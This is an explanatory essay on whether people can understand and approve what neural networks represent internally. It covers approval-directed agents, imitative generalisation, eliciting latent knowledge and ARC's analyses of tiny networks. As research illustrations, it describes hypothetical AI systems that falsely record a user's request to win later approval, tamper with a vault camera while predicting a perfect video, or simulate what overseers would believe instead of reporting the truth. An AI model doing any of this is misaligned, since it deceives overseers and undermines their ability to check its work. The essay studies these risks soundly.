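# Whether people can understand what a neural network has learned to represent, and why, well enough to approve it

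## What it would mean to approve a learned representation

A neural network is a program that computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Between the input (such as the pixels of a photograph) and the output (such as a caption), it produces intermediate lists that no person wrote and that people can't interpret at a glance. These lists are the network's representation of its input, and the network computes its output from them. Whether people can understand them matters to anyone who hopes to control an AI system by judging how it works as well as what it outputs. Around 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described an extreme version of this approach, in which people would score the internal representations and the network would learn to form ones that score well. He also identified an obstacle, which is that a person who scores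 a representation has to understand both the representation and why it is a good one to have.

### How a network comes by its representation

A network from the 1980s is small enough to work through by hand. It is one of the examples in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described the training procedure from which today's methods descend. The network decides whether a string of six binary digits reads the same in both directions. It has six input units, two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, then adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* calls the resulting number an "activation". Units at the same stage form a layer, and researchers who study large networks usually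 use "activation" to mean the whole list of numbers that a layer holds for one input, or for one word of it. In this network, the hidden layer's list contains two numbers.

Training starts from random weights. The procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. This is called end-to-end training because all parts of the network are adjusted only by how good the final output is. Nobody specifies what the two hidden units should stand for or scores them directly, yet they "come to represent important features of the task domain", as Rumelhart and colleagues put it.

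In *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a re-creation of the experiment, mirror-image positions end up with weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the sizes for the three pairs are in the ratio 1:2:4. Scaled down and reordered, one hidden unit's weights are 1, 2, 4, −4, −2, −1. The string 101101 then gives 1 + 0 + 4 − 4 − 0 − 1 = 0, as does every other palindrome. No other string gives 0, because no combination of 1, 2 and 4 cancels, whichever signs they take. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any string that is not a palindrome gives one of the two units a positive sum, and that unit switches on and suppresses the output. The network's designers had not expected such a neat solution.

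Nobody chose the 1:2:4 ratio; training produced it because it lowers the error. The university course text *Breaking Through* recounts that in 1969 nobody had a broadly effective way to train networks with hidden layers, though a person who knew the function they wanted could set the weights by hand. That person would also have known what each hidden unit was for. With end-to-end training, people no longer have to set the weights by hand, so they can build a network without knowing what its hidden units do.

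Large language models hold thousands of numbers per layer for every word, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features. A feature is a unit, or a direction in the activations (a fixed mixture of units), that they take to stand for one thing. The idea is old. In the longer chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on once it has a feature that detects when both are on. To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a part of a network said to carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers can be wrong that a feature stands for one thing or that a circuit carries out one computation.

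### Approval "all the way down"

Christiano's interest in representations came out of a broader design. *Approval directed agents*, a post on the wiki Arbital, describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer can use computers, assistants and a great deal of time. An agent that simply maximises this rating may find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake, so Christiano proposed basing the agent's internal decisions on approval as well. The agent would perform a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it, and no sensible overseer would approve of a search for the overseer's own errors. The agent cannot check every internal step this way, because predicting the overseer's approval also involves internal steps, such as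 moving data between registers. At the lowest level, the overseer can approve only the program or the rule, not each execution of it.

*Learning representations*, also on Arbital, applies this to neural networks. The post is undated, but Christiano last edited the index page of its blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, in February 2016. Its example is an image-captioning network that builds an internal representation of the scene, then uses it to predict how well a proposed sentence fits, updating the representation with each word. Ordinary training adjusts the encoding and decoding together to produce the right captions. Christiano wanted approval "all the way down", with people giving feedback on the intermediate representation and training optimising that feedback rather than the quality of the captions. An overseer shown a photograph of a dog on a beach and a list of numbers would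 have to rate the list as a representation of the scene.

Christiano saw two big problems with this. One is that neural networks need a great many examples, and human judgements are expensive. To reduce the number of judgements needed, Christiano proposed in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, another Arbital post, that the system carry out 99 per cent of its actions without review. For the remaining 1 per cent, a second learner decides whether to challenge the action, and the human scores only the challenged ones. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) then reported an algorithm, developed with DeepMind, that infers what people want from their judgements of which of two behaviours is better, and needs only small amounts of this feedback. But comparing two lists of activations is different from comparing two behaviours, and reducing the amount of feedback doesn't help if the person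 giving it cannot tell which list is better.

The other problem is that the human has to understand both the representation and the rationale for it. This is demanding even for plain actions. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of a system that flies a drone. Training it on how well it flies looks much easier than getting it to explain to a human operator why a particular motor command is right at a particular moment.

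### Why memory is the harder case

The captioning network can discard its representation once the caption is done, but many systems must store something at one step and read it back later, perhaps months later. Christiano thought it better to learn this memory by approval too, rather than have people approve only the actions and train the memory for whatever brings future approval. One of his reasons was that treating memory differently can, in principle, cause problems.

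Selecting a memory for its long-run results reintroduces long-run planning. Suppose a system earns approval each time it correctly recalls some fact. It could falsely record that its user asked it to write the fact down, and then write it down. It loses a little approval now because nobody asked for that, but gains more each time it later recalls the fact. Given what is in memory, each action is the one the user would most approve of. The long-run planning happens in the choice of what to store. Rewarding the memory only for its usefulness at the next step removes the incentive, but then the system has no reason to keep anything it does not need immediately.

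Another problem is that gradient descent (the nudging of weights described above) will not keep the stored state readable, even if a person can read it at first. Christiano warned that optimising the state like this compromises its format. The alternative was to treat writing something down, or forgetting it, as one more action for the overseer to score. A recent descendant of the approach mostly leaves memory aside. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described training on approval of each step, with no future reward passed back to earlier steps. This is meant to stop an agent from setting up a reward for itself several steps ahead. As Lindner pointed out, it does not stop the agent from winning approval by bad means within a single step, which is where an overseer's misunderstanding of a representation would cause harm.

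*Learning representations* offers two comparisons to show that the idea is not outlandish. When engineers handcraft features, they build a representation that they understand and have, in effect, already approved. Unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data, can score representations by a simple stand-in for approval. In both cases somebody understands something about the representation, and nobody has to collect millions of judgements. The question is then whether pre-training can improve until the final end-to-end tuning is "unnecessary or nearly superfluous". Christiano was less optimistic about recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, because that state can be closely tied to how the whole system acts, and end-to-end training seemed essential there.

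Large language models now acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, which supports this idea in one respect. But pre-training mostly consists of predicting the next word, which is itself end-to-end training on an output, and no one scores the resulting representation. The blog essay *alignment and control* (2025) makes a related complaint and calls for pre-training that learns good representations separately from behaviour, along the lines of a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it). The essay concedes that it is unclear how this would work in practice. It also would not by itself solve Christiano's problem, since a code can be unreadable even if it rebuilds an image very well.

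### Content, use and rationale

"Understanding a representation" can mean several things, and a person can have one kind of understanding without the others. In a later post Christiano imagined a reviewer who must judge the step "Write the current input to memory location 1724". *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a network that works roughly like this, learning to move a head along a memory tape and reading and writing as it goes. The instruction is clear, but the reviewer has no basis for a score. Whether 1724 is a sensible place for this input depends on what the system keeps there, which later steps will read from it, and why anyone would organise a memory in that way.

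These questions concern a representation's content (what it stands for), its use (how the rest of the system reads it) and its rationale (why it is a good way to represent that content for the task). *What is representation learning?* (Grosse, 2013) cites a definition from the vision scientist David Marr that covers content and use, in which a representation makes certain information explicit and an algorithm can operate on it. The numerals XXXVII and 37 have the same content, but only 37 is suited to adding in columns.

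A reviewer may know what a representation contains without knowing how the network uses it. For example, a reviewer who is told that location 1724 holds the date of the user's last message may not know whether a later step reads it to sort the messages or to guess when the user is asleep. In other cases, the reviewer knows the use but not the content. In *Inaccessible information*, Christiano describes a model that predicts what Alice will say next using a detailed representation of her thoughts. We know what the representation is for, and we can check the predictions, but we may have no way to get the model to report what Alice is thinking. The reviewer may even lack the concepts needed to understand the content. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* argues that a supervisor cannot rate a plan stated in concepts the supervisor doesn't have.

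The rationale is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a reviewer of the palindrome network knows that each hidden unit compares the two halves of the string (content) and that the output unit switches off when either hidden unit finds a difference (use). If the weights 1, 2, 4 were replaced by 1, 1, 1, both statements would still sound right, but the weighted sum would now be zero for the string 100010 and eleven other strings that are not palindromes. Only someone who knows why the ratio is 1:2:4 can tell the good representation from the bad one by inspection. A reviewer can also know the rationale while knowing very little about the content. For example, it is obvious why a translation system should carry a summary of the sentence so far, even if nobody can decode the summary.

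### Two meanings of approval

Christiano's overseer uses approval to train a model. Approval can also mean giving permission, as when a company decides whether to release a model. These two kinds of approval call for different standards.

If approval is used as a training signal, overseers must be able to give it often and with little effort, and it must rank alternatives. An overseer only needs to know that one representation is better than another, not that it is safe. Random mistakes in these judgements tend to average out, but systematic ones do not, because training pushes the network towards whatever the overseer wrongly likes. If overseers favour representations that look tidy, the network will learn to produce tidy-looking ones, whatever it computes with them. An overseer's understanding therefore has to remain reliable under training that, in effect, searches for gaps in it.

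Permission is a rarer decision, and the overseer can spend months on it. The network has not adapted to the overseer's blind spots, unless the developer keeps retraining until some version passes. But permission requires understanding the whole representation. Understanding nine tenths of it may be enough to rank it above another, but is useless for clearing it if the fault lies in the remaining tenth. Partial understanding is better suited to a veto, since one bad finding is enough to refuse. But Christiano described a dilemma in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, in which people can either sign off on what they cannot follow or refuse it and lose a large space of options.

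### What different kinds of evidence can test

Theoretical proposals, such as imitative generalisation and a scheme for computing in natural language, can show how an overseer might judge steps that are too large or too strange to read directly. They can also show where such a plan would fail even if every part worked as designed. Complete analyses of very small networks test whether anyone can recover the rationale of a learned representation at all, and how much effort that takes. Experiments in which people read single features mostly measure how well they grasp content. Concept bottleneck models first predict named human concepts and then base their answers on them, so experiments with these models test whether people judge better when the content is labelled. Tests of machine-written descriptions of activations check whether a description is faithful to what the network computes or merely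 sounds right.

Audits bear on approval as permission. Researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model during training and see whether auditors find it. Approval as a training signal needs its own test, because an explanation that is useful to an auditor may stop being true once a network trains against it. The training runs that used a judgement of the network's internals as feedback come closest to what Christiano proposed.

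## Theoretical proposals for making internal steps judgeable

In February 2016 Christiano proposed annotated functional programming, a way to avoid instructions like "Write the current input to memory location 1724", which a reviewer cannot judge without knowing the rest of the system. The learner keeps its working state in five to seven registers, each of which stores one short phrase of ordinary language. A phrase can have slots, which other phrases fill. The phrase's meaning comes from the language and stays the same however the learner uses it.

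### Steps written in words

Finding the length of a list shows how this works. Suppose the phrase for a list is "the list that starts with X and continues with Y", where X and Y are slots. For the list 4, 9, 2, the first slot holds 4 and the second holds another list, which starts with 9. The last slot in the chain holds "the empty list". The computation could then run as follows:

1. One register holds the question "what is the length of this list?" and another holds the list. The learner checks whether the list is empty, and it is not.
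2. The learner starts a fresh copy of itself, with its own registers, and gives it the same question about Y, the list 9, 2.
3. That copy does the same with the list 2, and the next copy does the same with the empty list. The empty list has length 0, so the last copy returns 0.
4. Each earlier copy adds one to the number it receives and returns the result. The copies return 1, 2 and finally 3.

At the end, the first copy's registers hold the question, the list and the phrase "the length of Y is 2". A reviewer who sees only these can approve "return 3" and reject "return 2". The reviewer doesn't need to know how the second copy arrived at 2, because somebody can judge that copy's steps the same way. An intermediate step, such as asking for the length of Y, is a little harder to judge because the reviewer has to see that a correct answer would help, but the reviewer still needs only the phrases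 in the registers.

The reviewer can read the content directly from the phrases. The phrases also determine much of how that content is used, since every later step has to take a phrase in its ordinary sense. The reviewer still has to work out the rationale. It is obvious why knowing the length of Y helps in finding the length of the whole list. It would be much less obvious why a Go program should compute some clearly worded property of the board, and a reviewer who rejected every step whose rationale was unclear would end up with a weak player.

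Training could also change the fixed meanings. If training rewarded only the final answer, the learner could come to use "the empty list" as a private signal for something else, much as end-to-end training spoils the format of a stored memory. So training has to use the overseer's approval for every step, including the choice of what to write down.

A more basic limitation is that much of what networks do well can't be broken into steps that fit in a phrase. Nobody can say in a few words how they recognise a dog's ear. Something also has to choose each step, and if a trained network does this, its activations are as unreadable as before. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer loosely resemble Christiano's design, but they carry information forward in their activations as well as in the written words, and nothing guarantees that the words accurately describe how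 the model reached its answer.

People may be able to read a step without learning why the system took it. Suppose an overseer wants an original short story, and a model returns one whose plot it took from an obscure magazine. Even a reader far more capable than the model might never find out. To evaluate an action, the overseer needs to know enough about how the system arrived at it, a general difficulty that Christiano called informed oversight. Evan Hubinger's essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) suggests that interpretability tools could help, because training could then reward a network for being transparent to its overseer. That requires some way for people to find out what the network has learned.

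### Knowledge that people can use

Imitative generalisation searches for knowledge that people can use and find plausible, instead of having people read what a network has learned. Christiano proposed it in 2020, and Beth Barnes published a simpler account in 2021, based on their work together at OpenAI.

In Barnes's example, people have a set of labelled photographs of dogs, D, and want to label a second set, D′. They know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart and have no guide to them. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some huskies in D′ stand on grass. A network trained end to end on D may learn to label a photograph "husky" if its lower half has a lot of white. This rule works throughout D but fails for the huskies in D′ that stand on grass.

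The scheme looks for the z that makes the following sum as large as possible:

M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y | x, z)

Here z is a body of background knowledge, such as a description of each breed. Each x is a photograph in D, y is its correct label, and Σ sums the second term over all the photographs. M_prior and M_L are networks that learn to predict human judgements. M_prior(z) estimates the logarithm of the probability people would give z before seeing any data. M_L(y | x, z) estimates the logarithm of the probability people would give the label y for the photograph x if they believed z. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring z is the one people would find most probable if they had time to study all of D and update on it correctly. Nobody has to study all of D, because each judgement concerns either z alone or z and a single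 photograph.

Some invented numbers show how the sum works. Suppose D has ten photographs, and compare two candidates for z.

| Invented figures | "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "If the lower half is mostly white, it is a husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the data | 0.1 (logarithm −2.3) | 0.001 (logarithm −6.9) |
| Probability given to each correct label | 0.90 | 0.95 |
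| Sum of logarithms over ten photographs | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | −3.4 | −7.4 |

The snow rule fits the photographs slightly better, since white pixels are easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf. It still isn't chosen, because people find it absurd as an account of what a husky is. People then use the chosen description to label a random sample of D′, where they can easily label a husky on grass. A third network learns to imitate these labels and labels the rest of D′, so it only has to handle the kind of photographs it trained on. The step from snow to grass, where an ordinary network would go wrong, relies on human judgement.

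The prior counts only once, but the advantage in fit grows with every photograph, so with these invented numbers the snow rule scores higher than the description once D has 86 photographs. A longer z could solve this by stating both that huskies look like wolves and that the huskies in this collection happen to stand on snow. It fits the data as well as the snow rule, people can believe it, and it shows which clue to ignore in D′. But the search has to find that z, and searching through long texts is hard.

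Imitative generalisation scores z by how well people can make predictions with it, so an explanation that sounds right but is useless scores badly. This is an advantage over the simpler plan of training a network to predict breeds and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Nothing in that plan would tie the explanation to the computation behind the prediction. However, imitative generalisation requires people to be able to do the task using z. Barnes described the scheme as a research proposal more than an algorithm, partly because nobody knew what form z should take.

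### Scoring a large body of claims

For tasks harder than identifying dog breeds, z would contain a great many claims, and people would have to judge the probability that they are all true. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) shows why this is hard. Suppose there are four ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, each with a probability of 0.9. Because they all make the same claim, the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. If we add the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true drops to about 0.8. Someone who treated all five as independent would instead calculate 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

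A person can sort five claims into two groups, but a network can generate a series of claims that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no obvious place to divide it. Even a good set of claims can also have a tiny probability of being entirely true. A thousand independent claims, each 99 per cent certain, have a joint probability of about 0.00004, and few people could say whether that number should be ten times larger.

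One reply is that people can compare two versions of z and say which is more plausible, instead of giving the number themselves. A network can then learn a score from many such comparisons. This helps when the two versions differ in one sentence, but much less when they differ in thousands of related sentences.

Rohin Shah's reply in the same discussion uses debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. One debater puts the probability of z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴. They repeatedly split z in half and keep the half they disagree about, until they reach a single sentence such as "a husky is a type of dog". The judge then rules on that sentence. Geoffrey Irving answered that this assumes judgements about one or two claims at a time contain enough information to reconstruct the probability of z. Shah thought the difficulty was instead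 in the final ruling, where the judge has to say how probable the sentence is given everything else in z, and that further debate could settle that question. Irving did not know what such a debate would look like.

An example with two coin tosses shows that Irving's assumption can fail. Take three claims: "the first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads" and "the two coins match". Any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last claim is instead "the two coins differ", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but the three cannot all be true. A judge who looks only at pairs therefore cannot distinguish a consistent set of claims from a contradictory one.

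Irving hoped that the assumption could be wrong in such cases and still be good enough. In a numerically stable calculation, rounding errors stay within a known bound, and even a clever adversary can't push them past it. A scheme for scoring z might have similar safety margins. But Irving and colleagues do not say what the margins would be, and Irving was unsure that the scheme works at all. I think the objection is stronger than the replies, at least for any z that has to cover a whole field of knowledge.

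A score for the whole of z would have to take account of contradictions that judging steps alone can miss. Irving and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, and that higher minimum wages make sense only if supply does not. An AI system could recommend both in separate conversations, with a good argument each time, and an overseer who judged each argument separately, as in annotated functional programming, would approve both. The contradiction appears only when somebody compares the assumptions behind the two answers.

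The other worry about z is its size. Christiano at first imagined that it could run to trillions of words, with a second network producing any particular word on request. AI assistants would look up the parts relevant to a question, so people would have to read only a little. This is fairly plausible for using z, since someone who wants to identify one dog needs only the entries for similar dogs, but less so for scoring z, where a false claim anywhere in z matters. Christiano later moved away from this idea and came to expect that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network. Irving likewise thought that z would probably end up being the network's weights.

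### A network with notes attached

If z is a network, people need notes to use it. Barnes described a version in which z consists of the weights and written annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The search adjusts both together.

An annotated network has the clearest advantage over text when the person labelling the photographs is blind. A purely written z would have to explain how to find edges in a grid of pixel values, how to combine edges into shapes, and so on up to ears and tails, which would make it far too long for anyone to follow. With an annotated network, the person can run it, read that the units for pointed ears, a thick coat and a bushy tail are active, and conclude that the dog is probably a husky, without needing to understand the lower layers.

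The annotations can be wrong, however. If somebody labels a snow-detecting unit "husky", predictions on D are as good as before, so the error has to show up in the prior. People judge whether the weights fit the annotations, and they can see that the supposed husky unit takes a strong input from a snow detector and none from the units for ears, tail or coat. They give this z a low score because no sensible account of huskies would rely on snow and ignore those features.

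This comes close to what Christiano asked for in *Learning representations*, since people score a network's internals and those scores affect training. They also judge all three things that matter, using the annotation for content, the connections for use, and their knowledge of dogs for rationale. But the example is easy because people already know what should make a dog a husky. Barnes left open what kind of annotation would, in general, let a person understand a computation well enough to judge whether it is plausible. The labels may also be incomplete, because a unit that responds to dog ears in most photographs may respond to something else in the rest.

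Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, had a related idea that skips the joint search. In Microscope AI, as *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, people train a network to make predictions, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the network act. With a translation network, they would ignore the translations and try to extract what it must have learned about the two languages. Microscope AI users try to read the network's knowledge after training, whereas imitative generalisation searches directly for knowledge in a readable form, but both methods fail if no readable form exists.

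According to Hubinger, Olah was optimistic that people could in principle turn a network back into something like computer code. The code would be faithful to the network and understandable, though perhaps as long as the Linux operating-system kernel. Olah also expected networks to become easier to interpret for a while as they grew more capable, because weak networks lack the capacity to form the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected the trend to reverse past roughly human performance, as networks began to use concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

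### Asking a model what it has worked out

An overseer might not need to read a network's internals if the network could be made to answer questions about them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this possibility with the story of a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show if the vault's security system takes a proposed sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out a sequence whose video they like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect.

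The predictor must have some information about the tampering, because it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train another component, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An overseer could reject any plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the theft worked.

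People can train the reporter only on cases that they understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

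They differ only where the video would fool a person, and people cannot supply correct labels for those cases. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator gets the better training score because it reproduces the mistakes. Training on human judgements of descriptions may therefore produce a system that describes what people already expect to find, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to approve a representation based on a verbal description.

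Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible case where it produces the wrong reporter. To keep the cases simple, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of facts and the probabilistic links between them. Several rounds bear directly on how much it would help if overseers were better informed.

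In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers think of only a few others and conclude that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is more accurate than the observers' beliefs, so a reporter that simulates the observers scores badly. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets these cases right, but it still fails if the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

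Next the builder proposes giving people AI assistants that do science on their behalf and explain the results honestly. The breaker replies that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less compute than training one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. In that case, the predictor would capture more about folding than the best explanation people have the resources to produce.

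The builder responds with imitative generalisation, which uses gradient descent to search for knowledge that people can use. The breaker replies that the most predictive model of the world might describe it in terms that don't include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted that model could predict the video very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. The same problem applies to the annotated network, because an annotator can write "diamond" next to a unit only if some unit, or combination of units, corresponds to a diamond.

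Christiano and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, along with the tool that turns it into video, we might work out how its variables correspond to chairs and people much faster than we could have discovered the program ourselves. The right correspondence might be obviously right once someone found it. But this is an intuition about how understanding tends to go, and they say they want a procedure for recognising the correct correspondence.

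The game also shows what argument alone can establish. The breaker needs only one coherent case, however unlikely, so a win refutes the claim that a method works for every network that training might produce. It does not show that the method would fail on the networks people actually build. The vault story, for example, doesn't settle whether gradient descent would find the direct translator or the human simulator in practice. If the breaker finds no such case, the method still has to be tested on real networks. Christiano and colleagues accept these limits because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. Experiments are needed to find out how long a person takes to understand a real representation and whether they understand it correctly.

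### Concepts that nobody has yet

The breaker's transistor example raises the problem that a supervisor may lack the concepts needed to judge a step, even if the AI describes it honestly. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, imagines an AI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is deliberate nonsense that stands for an idea no human has, so no supervisor could rate it, and neither could a network that has learned to imitate the supervisor's judgement. Annotated functional programming has the same problem, since a phrase has a definite meaning for the reviewer only if the reviewer has the concept.

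One reply is that the concepts may be less foreign than this suggests. In the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that today's models first learn from a vast amount of human writing. They need to learn very early what people mean by words like "honesty", which plausibly gives them many human-like representations. This makes a total mismatch like the one in the vault story less likely for language models. It is less reassuring about a network trained on protein structures or sensor readings. Even for a language model, the argument covers only concepts people already have, so it doesn't address Byrnes's problem, which is about concepts people lack. Carlsmith has acknowledged elsewhere that very capable agents may think in ways people can't understand, and that reading their motivations might then require help from AIs with greater than human ability.

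Another reply is that people can learn new concepts. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher, argues in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that people should expand what they know so that they can communicate with machines about what machines have learned. Olah's picture of alien concepts leaves room for this, because Olah expected them to take increasing effort to understand but not necessarily to be beyond reach. Learning them would differ from learning a difficult concept from a textbook, whose author already understands it and wants to pass it on. Someone would first have to extract the concept from the network's activations, and then check that the version people learned is the one the network uses.

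The vault story suggests that an overseer could manage with less understanding. An overseer who gets a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" can refuse a harmful plan without knowing any of the physics behind it. For an invention, the overseer would ask whether it poisons anyone or disables the off switch. The overseer would then be approving the representation's consequences, described in familiar words, rather than the representation itself. This aim is much more modest than Christiano's in 2016, but it may be enough to avoid disasters. It depends entirely on having the honest reporter that the builder and breaker failed to obtain.

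### What refusal costs

Overseers could avoid all this by rejecting whatever they do not understand. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. An overseer who always rejects such recommendations permanently gives up those designs.

How much that matters depends on who else is building AI. Christiano thought competitive pressure was most of the problem, since without it people would take the time to understand their systems first. He guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain even without competition, because most people want better things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. A developer who builds only accelerators that its physicists understand may lose to a less careful one who builds the others anyway.

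This is why Christiano and colleagues require a solution to use only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards. Microscope AI has trouble meeting such a standard because every action has to wait for a person or some other process to extract and apply the relevant knowledge. Olah agreed that it was unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves. Hubinger adds that developers with good interpretability tools and a strong lead over others might be able to rely on microscopes for some time. Rejecting a design would then delay those developers, and they could use the time to study it.

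## Complete analyses of very small networks

Barnes's annotated network depends on someone being able to say what each unit does. Experts have the best chance of doing so when a network is small enough to write out in full and they aren't rushed. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), trained on simple tasks that large language models do easily. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also worked extensively on one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

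ARC spent most of its time on networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second-largest.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. It has two hidden units and computes:

h₁ = ReLU(A x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(B h₁ + A x₁)

scores = C h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the pairs of values that the hidden units hold after the first and second numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A contains two weights, and B and C contain four each. The network picks the position with the higher score.

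Studying the trained network allowed ARC to write down a version that never makes a mistake:

| Weights | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A, from the input to the two units | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1, after rescaling |
| B, from each unit to itself | −1 | Negative, at most 1 in size |
| B, from each unit to the other | 1 | Positive, at least 1 |
| C, from each unit to the score for its own position | 1 | Positive |
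| C, from each unit to the other score | −1 | Negative |

Suppose the hand-built network reads 3 and then 1. After the first number, its units hold 3 and 0, because the second unit receives −3 and ReLU turns that into 0. At the next step, the first unit receives −3 from itself and 1 from the input, and ReLU turns the sum, −2, into 0. The second unit receives 3 from the first unit and −1 from the input, so it holds 2. The first position scores −2 and the second scores 2, so the network correctly picks the second. In general, the first unit ends up holding x₁ − x₀ and the second holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative result replaced by 0. A reader needs only subtraction to see what the units stand for and why this is a good way to do the task.

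The trained network's weights have the same signs but less regular sizes, and it makes an error on about one input in 13,000. ARC could predict this rate from the weights. Let D be the second score minus the first, which should be positive whenever x₀ is larger than x₁. The network only multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, so D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that change only when a hidden unit switches on or off. These switches divide the input plane into six wedges that meet at the origin.

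In four of the wedges only one hidden unit is on at the end, and the network is always right. For example, when x₀ is positive and x₁ is well below it, a₀ is larger than a₁, so a₀x₀ is larger than a₁x₁ and D is positive. In the other two wedges both units are on. These wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so the network is reliable there only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. ARC found that they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

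The network therefore changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from x₀ = x₁. It makes errors in the two thin slivers between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Each sliver spans about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they cover about 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle. The test inputs come from a normal distribution that is equally dense in every direction, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.

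### Two ways to test an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure. The alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example. Suppose there is a simple argument for expecting a network's average output to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that somebody tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs as 1 but keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0, because it has found nothing in the network that connects them to the hundred.

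One test of a mechanistic estimate is whether it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimate for the ten-parameter network passes easily, because it took only a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

ARC's stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. A check that had an even chance of coming out either way adds 1 bit, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 adds 11. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we have it.

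ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, and each could have given either output, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and brings the total down to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because "P or not P" is always true.

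For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in B is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for whether a₀ or a₁ is larger in each of the four safe wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities

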